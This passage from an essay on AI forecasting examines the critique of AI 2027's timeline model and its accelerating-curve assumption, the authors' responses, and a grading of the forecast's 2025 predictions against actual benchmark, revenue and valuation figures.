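| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 37 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, an AI that could barely do anything would be only eight months behind. A Reddit user tried the same change in the original simulation, which also included other curves and a speed-up from AI research. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most common date was still mid-2026.

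A sensitivity analysis that varied only the starting horizon would have correctly shown little effect on this curve, and the person running it might have concluded that the forecast was robust. But the parameter that mattered was the 10%, for which the original model had no range.

titotal had other complaints:

- Running the model backwards implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of AI's help, while one of the forecasters put that help at 3–30%.
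- The write-up described fitting a curve to a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates instead.
- A graph that the team shared as the model's prediction didn't come from the model.

He also drew six curves that one could defend as fitting METR's data by explaining away the points they missed. Their forecasts for the superhuman coder's arrival ranged from less than a year away to never. The two fastest, one of which used a forecaster's central values from the *AI 2027* model, predicted that it would arrive during 2026 and have failed or are about to fail. The other four are still possible.

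Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments on *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding errors, admitted that the graph was unrepresentative, withdrew one of their arguments for the accelerating curve, and agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. But they still defended the idea of acceleration, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They also said that without any built-in acceleration, the rest of their model still gave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

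The AI 2027 forecasters' main defence was that a forecaster has to include important effects even when nobody has measured them. I think this is right, since leaving an effect out means assuming it is zero. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* similarly argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a fit to past data. But a forecaster should model an unmeasured effect with several different curves and a wide range, and the original model had one accelerating curve with a fixed rate. In *The practical value of flawed models*, even a sympathetic reader reports setting the chance of that curve to roughly zero when trying out the code.

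Lifland's update in June 2025 gave the 10% a range, and the model that followed in December let users choose a steady or even a slowing trend. A simple test of whether an absurd input produces an absurd answer would have caught the problem earlier.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions that its authors could check them against events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but the quantitative results were more mixed.

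| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months among the top US companies |

For each quantity, they estimated the pace of progress as a fraction of the predicted pace. The coding score, for instance, was predicted to rise 13 points from 72% but rose 2.5, about a fifth as much. Flaws in the test partly explain the shortfall. OpenAI later audited 138 of the test's 500 problems and found that at least 59% of those had checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder.

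Their headline figure of 65% depends on how they average the predictions. Averaging by category gives 58–66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which was mostly on schedule and which they consider less informative than capability.

The choice of pace changes the date when the takeoff ends. *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, and its takeoff ends 32 months later, in December 2027. At 65% of that pace, the 32 months become 49, and the takeoff ends in mid-2029. It ends in mid-2028 at 84% of the pace and in late 2029 at 58%. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the end of the takeoff in mid-2030.

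The grade for one prediction depended on what it was compared with. Progress in METR's 80% time horizon was running at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that matched the story, but at 0.66 times the pace of the graph the team had shared, which contained an error. A forecaster who wants a fair grade later should save the model's actual output on the day of publication.

In November, the project put AI's contribution to research ahead of the story. In February, it put that contribution behind the story, largely because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. The reversal partly reflects faster progress, but it also shows how poorly anyone could measure the quantity the story depends on most.

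The grades cover only the first nine months of the story, which mostly extend trends that were already visible when it was written. The step that critics dispute, from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, happens in 2027.
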